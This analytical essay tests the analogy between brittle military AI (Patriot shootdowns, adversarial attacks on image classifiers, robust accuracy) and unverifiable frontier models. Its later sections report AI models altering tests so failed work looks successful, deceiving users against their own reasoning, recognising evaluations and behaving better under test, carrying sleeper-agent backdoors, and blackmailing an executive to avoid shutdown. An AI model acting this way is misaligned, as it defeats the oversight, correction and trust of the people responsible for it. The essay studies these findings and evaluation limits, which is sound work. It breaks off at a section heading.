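# Brittle military AI and unverifiable frontier AI: where the analogy breaks down

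## What the analogy says and how to test it

For decades, armed forces have relied on automated systems to recognise things such as vehicles in photographs, faces in crowds and missiles in radar returns. Some of these systems have failed in war in ways their users did not expect, and people have died. Analysts now cite these failures as a warning about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which companies and governments are deploying although nobody can verify how they will behave. These analysts are reasoning by analogy, inferring from one technology's failures that another will fail in a similar way. The strength of their argument depends on whether the cause of the earlier failures is also present in frontier models.

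### The two kinds of system

A narrow perception system does one recognition task, such as recognizing faces, using either rules written by engineers or a model trained on examples of the task. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the face recognition system that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine. Given a photograph, the system looks for the same face in a collection that, by the company's account, holds 10 billion images, 2 billion of them faces from Russian social media. The paper adds that the system's overall reliability remains unclear.

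A frontier model can do many tasks, and once a developer connects it to software tools, it can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of actions by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, can write code and test it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that this model occasionally altered the tests, even when told not to, so that a failed coding task looked like a success, which a face matcher has no way to do.

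The line between the two is less sharp than the examples suggest. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes narrow applications, such as image recognition, from systems that plan and reason, but adds that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. Armed forces are also adopting frontier models.

A system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when inputs differ from those it was trained or tested on. The difference can arise by accident, or an opponent can create it with an adversarial example, which is an input altered to cause a model error. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air defence system from the late 1970s, describes the system as brittle in *Patriot Wars* because its algorithms could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

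A system is unverifiable when no available test, proof or inspection justifies high confidence in how it will behave in use. CNAS traces the difficulty to how neural networks are made. Training adjusts as many as trillions of numerical parameters until the outputs look right, without engineers writing the network's rules, and nobody can tell from the parameters how the network will behave. Unverifiability concerns what people know about a system rather than how well it works. An unverifiable model may perform very well for years, and a brittle system may have code that any competent engineer can read.

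A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended. In one experiment that CNAS recounts, researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran the course competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and the two objectives were indistinguishable in the training levels.

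### The argument in premises

People who use the analogy tend to gesture at it, so it helps to write the steps down:

1. Militaries relied on automated recognition systems whose failures they could not predict.
2. Pressure to field the systems outran assurance, the work of gathering evidence that they were safe to use.
3. People died as a result.
4. Companies and governments now deploy frontier models under similar ignorance and similar pressure.
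5. Therefore people should expect similar failures, and should take similar precautions.

Writers who agree on little else support the claim about pressure in step 4. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who are critics of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China is speeding up military adoption of AI and weakening risk thresholds that engineers and regulators have developed since the early nuclear age. CNAS calls the US government's urgency appropriate, but it also describes developers who are competing for market share and find it hard to divert scarce talent and computing power to alignment. It adds that outsiders can hardly assess these developers' alignment efforts. Neither paper measures the pressure, but their agreement is some evidence for it.

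Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history, and anyone can check them. The cases that analysts usually have in mind all involve Patriot.

### The Patriot cases

Patriot is a mobile surface-to-air missile system that the Army first fielded in 1984. Its radar detects an object, and its computer performs the narrow perception task of classifying the radar track. A launch then needs the crew's authorisation, except in automatic mode, where the computer fires unless somebody stops it.

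On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there never engaged it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traces the failure to an error in how the battery's computer calculated time. After detecting an object that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and then processed only the radar returns from that area, called the "range gate". The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into a number with a fractional part, using registers only 24 bits long. The conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. After one hour the calculated time was off by 0.0034 seconds. The Dhahran battery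 had been running for more than 100 hours, and at 100 hours the error was 0.3433 seconds, enough to move the range gate 687 metres.

Patriot's failure fits the definition of brittleness well, because the system was used in conditions its designers had not planned for and its performance dropped abruptly. The designers built it for Europe, to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected it to run for a few hours before moving on. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. The clock error grew smoothly, but according to the Patriot Project Office, the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after roughly 20 hours.

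Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its airfield. Its "friend or foe" transponder did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer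 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The US Navy lost an F/A-18 soon afterwards. According to Hawley, commanders had reacted to the Tornado incident by keeping launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire before someone took a second look. Radar interference then produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile at the expected position and found the F/A-18 instead. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, counts three aircrew lost in the two incidents.

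How well do these cases bear out steps 1 to 3? Less well than people usually assume.

Step 1 is hard to defend as worded, because the Army had warnings. On 11 February 1991, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Simple extrapolation would have given the 20-hour limit, but GAO found that Army officials did not do it because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. They wrote a correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

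In 2003 the pattern was similar. The friend-or-foe equipment performed badly, which the Defense Science Board called "not exactly a surprise", since training exercises had shown the same problem many times. Hawley had written an unpublished paper in 1992 on the dangers of running Patriot automatically, and he reports that a specialist on the Army's investigation told him it "predicted everything that happened". This is his recollection of praise for his own work, so it deserves somewhat less weight, but the dated Israeli data and the training exercises do not depend on him. Step 1 would be better stated as the claim that militaries *did not* predict the failures, although people within their reach had much of the information they needed. Caution or better science would be the remedy if nobody could have known, but if somebody did know, a good part of the remedy is an organisation that listens.

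Step 2 holds for 1991 better than for 2003. During the Gulf War, programmers modified Patriot's software six times within months. US commanders declined to attach data recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, so the Army learned of the clock error from the Israelis, who had attached them. It looks like wartime pressure led the Army to change the system faster than it could check it. But the Army then had twelve years, mostly of peace, and by Hawley's account it reduced its crews' experience and training in that time out of misplaced confidence in the system, which suggests complacency more than haste.

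On step 3, the deaths are undisputed, but the software was only one of several causes. The British inquiry listed the classification criteria alongside the rules of engagement, crew training, missing communications equipment, airspace planning and a fault in the Tornado itself. The Defense Science Board pointed to a mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its crews learned to trust the software, as they would have to under heavy missile attack. But the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

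A difference in technology also weakens the analogy. Patriot ran on rules that people had written. The Ministry of Defence summary speaks of criteria "programmed into the Patriot computer", and GAO's investigators confirmed the clock error by reviewing the assembly-language programs and selected machine instructions. Nobody can check a neural network this way. Trained recognition systems such as Clearview's differ from Patriot, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes trained targeting systems as difficult for operators to understand or audit, and hence unpredictable in combat. In that respect they resemble frontier models far more than Patriot does. So a person who speaks loosely of "brittle military AI" is probably combining the deaths from a programmed system with the opacity of trained ones. Wood and colleagues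 argue that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always transfer to another. If they are right, the step from Patriot to a general-purpose model needs even more justification.

CNAS avoids this mistake. It cites the Patriot accidents as failures of conventional software and says that decades of testing and verification have since worked reasonably well for such software. It then argues that neural networks break the assumption that testing relied on. This argument depends on a difference between the two kinds of software, which raises the question of when differences weaken an analogy and when they help it.

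### When an analogy supports its conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably or plausibly has that feature too. Here Patriot is the source and frontier models are the target.

The entry credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with naming the parts of an analogy. The *positive analogy* is the set of known likenesses, such as the use of both Patriot and frontier models in conditions their designers had not planned for. The *negative analogy* is the set of known differences, such as that between written rules and trained parameters. The *neutral analogy* contains facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. For instance, a longer trial run would have exposed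 Patriot's clock error, but it is an open question whether any longer or harder trial would expose the faults that matter in a frontier model. Harmful failure, the feature that the argument is meant to carry over from source to target, also starts out in the neutral analogy.

Adding up the likenesses and subtracting the differences does not show how strong an analogy is. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, have the same logical structure. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments do, because the shared structure has nothing to do with why swans flock. Similarly, Patriot and frontier models may both run on computers, cost a great deal and interest the Pentagon, but none of this bears on whether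 they fail alike.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in 1966. She set out an analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target, with likenesses running across the columns and causal relations running down each one. Her test depends mainly on the causal relations. In the source, the known likenesses must be causally tied to the further feature that the analogy is used to infer, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of tie could hold in the target. The target must also not be known to lack anything essential to the source. Physicists once modelled heat on a flowing fluid, and by Hesse's standard that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

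Her test is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His inference was reasonable, even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. Paul Bartha's later account allows for such cases. He requires a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the inferred feature, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. He also requires *potential for generalisation*, which means there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no critical difference that would break it. For Patriot the looser standard makes little practical difference, because official inquiries have described the causes.

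A difference between two cases can strengthen an argument by analogy if it removes something that was holding the effect back. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, and some scientists have inferred from this that Mars might have supported life. Early Mars was warmer than Mars is today, and so less like Antarctica, but the inference is stronger for early Mars because the microbes thrive despite the cold. Readable code similarly held back failures in Patriot, since it let engineers find and correct the clock error. Frontier models have no equivalent, so the contrast CNAS draws can strengthen the warning. However, most frontier models also don't control missile launchers, and that difference weakens the warning.

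The two halves of step 5 also need different amounts of support. The claim that people should *expect* similar failures implies that such failures are likely. Precautions may require only that the possibility is serious enough to look into, a much lower standard and the only one that many respectable scientific analogies were meant to meet. But whether similar precautions would help depends on what causes the failures. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which makes sense if the trouble was that crews had too little say over an automatic system. It is much less obvious what the same measure would do about a model that alters its own tests.

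So the test needs a statement of what linked the likenesses to the deaths in Patriot's case. No single fault runs through all three incidents: one was a rounding error, one an over-broad rule combined with a silent transponder, one a phantom track combined with a misunderstood order. What they share is looser. The system met conditions for which its designers had not prepared it, its output was wrong, and the people in charge had neither the information nor the time to catch the error before it cost lives. Whether frontier models can bring about harm by the same route, or by a different and perhaps worse one, depends on five questions:

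1. What can testing show about how each kind of system will behave in use?
2. Where do failures come from: unfamiliar conditions, outsiders who cause them on purpose, or an objective that the system itself pursues?
3. What could justify deploying a system before the assurance is complete, and does commercial competition justify it in the way that wartime danger might?
4. How many people does one failure reach, and how many copies of the system fail at the same time?
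5. How much can people undo afterwards?

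## What testing can and cannot show about each kind of system

A test can predict how a system will perform in use only if the tester can tell right outputs from wrong ones and the test cases resemble those that come up later. Patriot's testing failed the second condition, and a longer trial run would have exposed its clock error. Trained perception systems have the same weakness in a worse form, because engineers can't check them by reading the code instead. With frontier models, the first condition is also doubtful, and the second can fail in a way that it could not with Patriot.

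### Counting errors on labelled data

Suppose an air force wants software to find missile launchers in aerial photographs. Analysts mark every launcher in several thousand photographs, which produces labelled data. Developers train a model on most of these photographs, then run it on the rest and compare its output with the analysts' marks. The share of right answers is the model's accuracy. Testers can also count the launchers it missed (false negatives) separately from the trucks and sheds it reported as launchers (false positives), which is useful because the two errors have different consequences in war.

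This works because analysts can agree on the right answer for most photographs before the test starts, though they may argue over a launcher half hidden by trees. An officer who knows nothing about neural networks can understand the score. People can often check the output in use as well. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argues that in narrow uses staff have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, so they can second-guess the software.

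But the score is an average over one set of photographs, and it predicts performance only on similar ones. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the Pentagon's usual way of judging whether a technology is mature ignores this limit. Technology Readiness Levels run from 1, when the basic principles have been observed, to 9, when the system has been proven in operations. A model can reach level 7 with a prototype that works in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical systems, they say, mostly fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so one good demonstration is better evidence for a gearbox than for a neural network. They support this with argument and illustrations rather than measurements, but an Air Force trial is a fairly clear example of the problem they describe.

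### The Air Force trial

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first used a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then switched to one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

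The 90 per cent that Simpson described was the program's confidence in its own answers. The headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated in a news digest that December, can easily be misread to mean that the Air Force had believed the program to be 90 per cent accurate. A classifier typically computes a score for each possible label, and the highest score is treated as its confidence. If the scores are well calibrated, answers with 90 per cent confidence are right about nine times in ten. In this trial they were right about one time in four. Training fits the scores to the training data, and nothing in ordinary training makes them fall when the data change.

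The trial is limited as evidence. The evidence comes from one officer's spoken account, with a rounded figure, and Defense One gives no sample size. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell from the account which change caused the failure. Testing did find the fault, because the Air Force had data from the second sensor and knew the right answers. Operators who used the program with that sensor in a war would have seen only its answers and its high confidence.

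The remedy is more data from more angles, which a driverless car company can collect itself. Photographs of Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to get, as Defense One points out, so developers increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have. Whether a test on artificial images predicts performance on real missiles depends on how closely the images resemble those missiles.

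### An opponent who looks for the gap

In war, the enemy will change the conditions, as the testers did in the Air Force trial, and will look for the changes that work best. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023), an article on the military news site Task & Purpose, retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* about a detector that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built to notice people approaching a squad. In that account, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the detector for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged them to touch the robot without being detected.

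Eight Marines tried to approach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked up holding a stripped fir tree in front of him.

Task & Purpose got the story from Scharre, who got it from Phil Root of DARPA, and it concerns one day with an early system. Scharre told the site that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The story is therefore weak evidence of how good detectors are, but it illustrates well how little an average score means against somebody who is searching for failures. If engineers had kept back some of the six days' footage and tested the detector on it, the detector would probably have done well, because that footage also showed Marines walking. But even if it had caught 99 per cent of approaches, an opponent who discovered what the other one per cent had in common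 would approach that way every time, and the detector's accuracy against him would be close to zero.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The Marines improvised. An attacker with a computer can calculate an adversarial example instead, and researchers have a precise definition of one. Let f be a classifier and x an image with the correct label y, which the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = y. An altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

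‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the image's pixel values, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The bound ε is small enough that a person would still give the altered image the label y. One common measure of size, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. Another, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the same formula used for the straight-line distance between two points.

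To find a suitable δ, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the model's error, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This is easiest in a *white-box* attack, where the attacker has the model's parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker trains a stand-in model, calculates the changes on that, and hopes they also fool the target. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tried both on a simple classifier that classified 73 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The white-box attack cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. The black-box attack still cut it to 18 per cent when the attackers had neither the training data nor the right design for the stand-in.

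Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for *every* perturbation δ within the bound. A single successful perturbation counts as a failure on that image, even if millions of others don't change the label.

Nobody can try every δ, so in practice researchers attack the model as hard as they can and count the images that survive. The best-known public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, uses a standard battery of white-box and black-box attacks called AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took the 186 models on the leaderboard that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data, and compared them with ordinary models. These are the results for the most robust model in each category:

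| Image set | Largest change allowed | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

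A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would hardly notice. Even so, the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls from about 94% to about 75%. Researchers don't seem to be closing the gap quickly, since the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel finds that the CIFAR-10 models tested under the 8/255 bound average 12 points lower in clean accuracy than the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from older or weaker designs, and it shrinks to 7.6 points when the comparison is with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. An armed force that expects many poor photographs and few clever attackers could reasonably prefer the less robust model.

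The robust figures may be optimistic for two reasons. First, a stronger attack might succeed on images where AutoAttack failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore invite attacks tailored to particular models, especially where AutoAttack appears to have overestimated robustness. Second, each figure holds for only one type and size of perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacks ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under three measures of perturbation size, with several bounds for each, on the ground that a test with a single measure can miss a model's worst failures.

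### A guarantee, and the man under the box

For one family of classifiers, researchers can replace "we attacked it and it survived" with a proof. The method is called randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

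R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the system's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

An attacker who moves the image by a distance r also moves all its noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case this lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The answer can change only once the two are equal, and solving for r gives the formula for R. In the example both probabilities reach 50 per cent at r = 0.64. More noise gives a larger radius if pA and pB stay the same, but they usually don't, because heavy noise makes images harder to classify. In practice the system can only estimate the probabilities from a finite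 number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

Such a guarantee would probably not have covered the Marines' cardboard box. Suppose an image has 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the box covers a tenth of it and changes each value there by 0.3. That alters about 15,000 values, so the ℓ2 size of the change is 0.3 × √15,000, or roughly 37, while the guarantee covers changes only up to 0.64.

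Making the radius 50 or 60 times larger would not be a sensible fix, even if it were possible. The images within a distance of 37 from a photograph of a man in a field also include photographs of the same field without him. A system that returned "person" for all of them would be wrong about the empty field. The mathematical definition relies on a bound within which the right label never changes, but a disguise can change the image by more than any such bound.

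The guarantee is also only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. An engineer could compute a radius for the photograph of the box. If the system labels that photograph "no person", the proof shows that small changes to the pixels won't change that label.

### What happened in the field

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could set pixel values directly, which an enemy on a battlefield usually can't do. Zhang and colleagues tested how well such attacks work in the physical world. They drove a Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They tried to hide the Jeep from three object-detection models using printed patches with patterns calculated to confuse the models. To favour the attacker, they assumed complete knowledge of each model.

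When they inserted the patches digitally into the images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches did much less. At low altitude they distracted the models, which could for instance split the Jeep into two objects, but above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. For the distances at which real surveillance aircraft work, the researchers estimate that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field. They also calculate that even if an attack fooled the model on 99 per cent of video frames, the model would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for software to track it. (The figure is an average. If the successful frames came in clusters, the vehicle could stay hidden for longer stretches.)

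Radar tests gave a similar result, though only in simulation. A model trained to find vehicles in radar images scored 57 per cent on mean average precision, a measure that requires it to both locate a vehicle and name its type. Adding small metal reflectors to the vehicles cut the score to 32 per cent, but retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56 per cent.

The paper concludes that attacks designed to hide objects are a smaller risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. This seems right for the attacks it tested, although one Jeep and three models are a small sample. It leaves out decoys, which try to make a system report objects that aren't there. It also leaves out how an attacker might get into the network and alter images digitally, on the grounds that an intruder who got that far could do more destructive things.

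One of the three models in the report often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch on it, and two of them had not been built for desert, so the report should not be taken as reassurance about perception systems in general. One reason the report gives for worrying less about calculated attacks is that ordinary methods of hiding, such as a cardboard box, are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. An army can therefore learn rather little about the disguises it is most likely to meet from robust accuracy, the quantity that thousands of papers have tried to measure and improve.

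### Tests without an answer key

Some tests of frontier models resemble tests of classifiers, because a mathematics problem has a right answer and a program either runs or doesn't. Even then, the number of tests passed can mislead, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 altered the tests it was supposed to pass. But nobody has a list of right answers for much of what people want these models to do.

A model that summarises intelligence reports for a commander is hard to test. Two good analysts would write different summaries of the same reports, and a summary could be accurate in every sentence but omit the one fact that mattered. To grade a summary, a tester would have to decide what the commander needed to know, which is most of what the model was supposed to do.

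Browne and Bailey run into this problem even though they consider only narrow systems. They propose "alignment" as one of five gates that a military AI system must pass, meaning that its behaviour should fit its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. They admit that measuring this is partly a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how aligned is enough, and that complete assurance is arguably impossible. They suggest that a system should pass if extensive testing reveals no violations of certain constraints. That could work for one of their examples, a munition that circles over an area and must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, because officers can write those constraints down. Nobody has written a complete list of constraints for a model that drafts plans, writes code and answers questions, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

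The right behaviour may also depend on who is asking. CNAS points out that national security work routinely requires withholding information from people without clearance, and sometimes requires deception. Refusing a request could therefore be right with one user and wrong with another, so testers have to label the whole situation, including who holds what authority, whereas the launcher analysts only had to label a picture.

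Researchers have partial substitutes for an answer key, such as looking for contradictions in the model's own output. Frontier models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, it found what CNAS describes as nontrivial amounts of "knowing" deception, where the reply to the user contradicted the chain of thought. The model sometimes invented facts and citations, and sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. Testers can check for such contradictions without knowing the right answer, but only if the chain of thought is informative, and CNAS warns that training a model not to write down its misaligned reasoning may only hide the problem.

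General-purpose models are hard to test mainly because users keep bringing them new kinds of work, so testers have no settled population of tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Testers of image classifiers can get by with a few thousand photographs, out of an astronomically large number of possible ones, because the photographs in use resemble those in the test. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, whereas an agent takes a series of steps, each of which affects what it meets next. With ten plausible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, which would take about three million years to try at a million per second. That number alone doesn't show that agents can't be tested adequately, because classifiers also have too many possible inputs to try them all.

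### Models that recognise a test

Even if testers had a realistic sample of tasks and a reliable way to grade the results, they would still need a frontier model to behave in the test as it behaves in use. This is not a concern with an image classifier, which has no information about why it is receiving a photograph. Frontier models have learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, some of it about AI tests, and they can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

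According to CNAS, on some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be undergoing a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. CNAS adds that more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, seems to increase this awareness considerably. Both models date from 2025 and Anthropic has released newer ones since, so the figures are better evidence that the rate can rise steeply between successive models than of the current rate.

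The figures record how often the model *indicated* awareness, so the true share would be higher if it sometimes detected signs of a test without mentioning them. Its output might also mention a possible test during ordinary use. Awareness alone does not weaken the evidence, because a model that detects a test may still behave as usual, just as a soldier may during an inspection he knows about.

Testers therefore need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with evaluation awareness, the model became more prone to misaligned behaviour. This is quite direct evidence that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them. It isn't conclusive, since the intervention could have disturbed other things as well, and it doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour in real use. But it gives testers reason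 to worry that the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

Anthropic has also shown that behaviour which depends on a cue can survive testing. Its researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. This is a reason not to treat a clean evaluation as proof that such behaviour is absent, though it isn't evidence that the behaviour often arises by itself, since the researchers put it there on purpose.

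Leading models failed another Anthropic test, set in a simulated company where they could read and send email. They could discover that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly used this as blackmail to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers accept that so many cues encouraging harmful action would rarely occur together in real use. CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still misbehaviour and limits the assurance that a developer can offer.

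Both sides have a point, and they disagree largely about what the test is for. The experiment is close to useless for estimating how often models will blackmail people, but one clear failure is enough to cast doubt on the claim that they won't. The developers would have learned much less from a pass, because a model could pass just because it suspects the scene is staged.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

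It's possible to put numbers on how much evidence recognition destroys. Suppose that a developer runs a model 3,000 times and observes no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of getting n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

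(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p the solution is very nearly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 3,000, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

The calculation is sound, but its result applies to actual use only if the runs are a fair sample of that use. Suppose the model identifies 80 per cent of the runs as tests, and its behaviour in those runs is no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. Only 600 runs are then informative, and the bound rises to 3/600, or 0.5 per cent. To get back to 0.1 per cent, the developer would need 15,000 clean runs in total.

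| Share of the 3,000 runs recognised as tests | Informative runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| 80% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 150 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

Raising the recognition rate from 10 to 80 per cent, roughly the step from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 on those tests, makes the bound four and a half times weaker. That is unwelcome but manageable, and one could fairly object that recognition seems a modest problem on these numbers.

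The table's assumptions favour the developer. It assumes that the developer knows which runs the model recognised as tests, but a model may not mention this. It also treats the remaining 600 runs as a random sample of real work, when they are more likely to be the plainest tasks, because an elaborate scenario with a tempting opportunity for misconduct looks like a test. If serious misconduct occurs only in situations of that sort, the 600 runs may not include any, and the bound of 0.5 per cent would not apply to serious misconduct. It is also doubtful that the runs are independent, because 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each provide much less evidence than 3,000 different ones.

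### Changed conditions and recognised tests compared

The same arithmetic applies to a perception system used in conditions that differ from its test. Suppose a target recogniser has a proven failure rate below 0.1 per cent in test conditions, but 5 per cent of the images it receives in use come from an angle that nobody tested. If it fails on all of those images, its overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1 per cent, about fifty times the bound from the test. If it gets a quarter of them right, as the Air Force program did at a new angle, the rate is still about 3.8 per cent. On these numbers, changed conditions weaken the test evidence considerably more than a model's ability to recognise 80 per cent of its tests as tests.

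Test recognition is more worrying than brittleness mainly because testers can keep exposing brittle failures with new tests. When conditions change, a brittle system still applies the same function to its inputs, and only the inputs differ. Once somebody thinks of the new angle and gets labelled photographs from it, the failure shows up in an ordinary count, as it did for Simpson's testers. Collecting the photographs may be slow and expensive, and an opponent may always come up with another disguise, but each new test adds something. Even the failure of the agent that ran past its coin became visible when researchers thought of moving the coin.

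A model may recognise a test from a cue the tester overlooked and behave differently than it would in real use, even if the task matches real use in every respect the tester considered. Repeating the test with the same cue doesn't help. The tester has to find and remove the cue, and a more capable model may then respond to a fainter one. When a system fails because conditions have changed, by contrast, better perception generally helps.

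A model's recognition that it is being tested is formally a special case of changed conditions, in which the condition that changes is whether anybody is testing. But a tester can photograph missiles from a new angle before a war, while no test can include the condition that nobody is testing. A developer can try to imitate that condition closely, as OpenAI did when it drew on realistic conversations for GPT-5, or look inside the model for signs of recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The remaining option is to monitor the model in real use, where the sample is the right one but failures affect real users.

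## Outside attackers and a system's own goals

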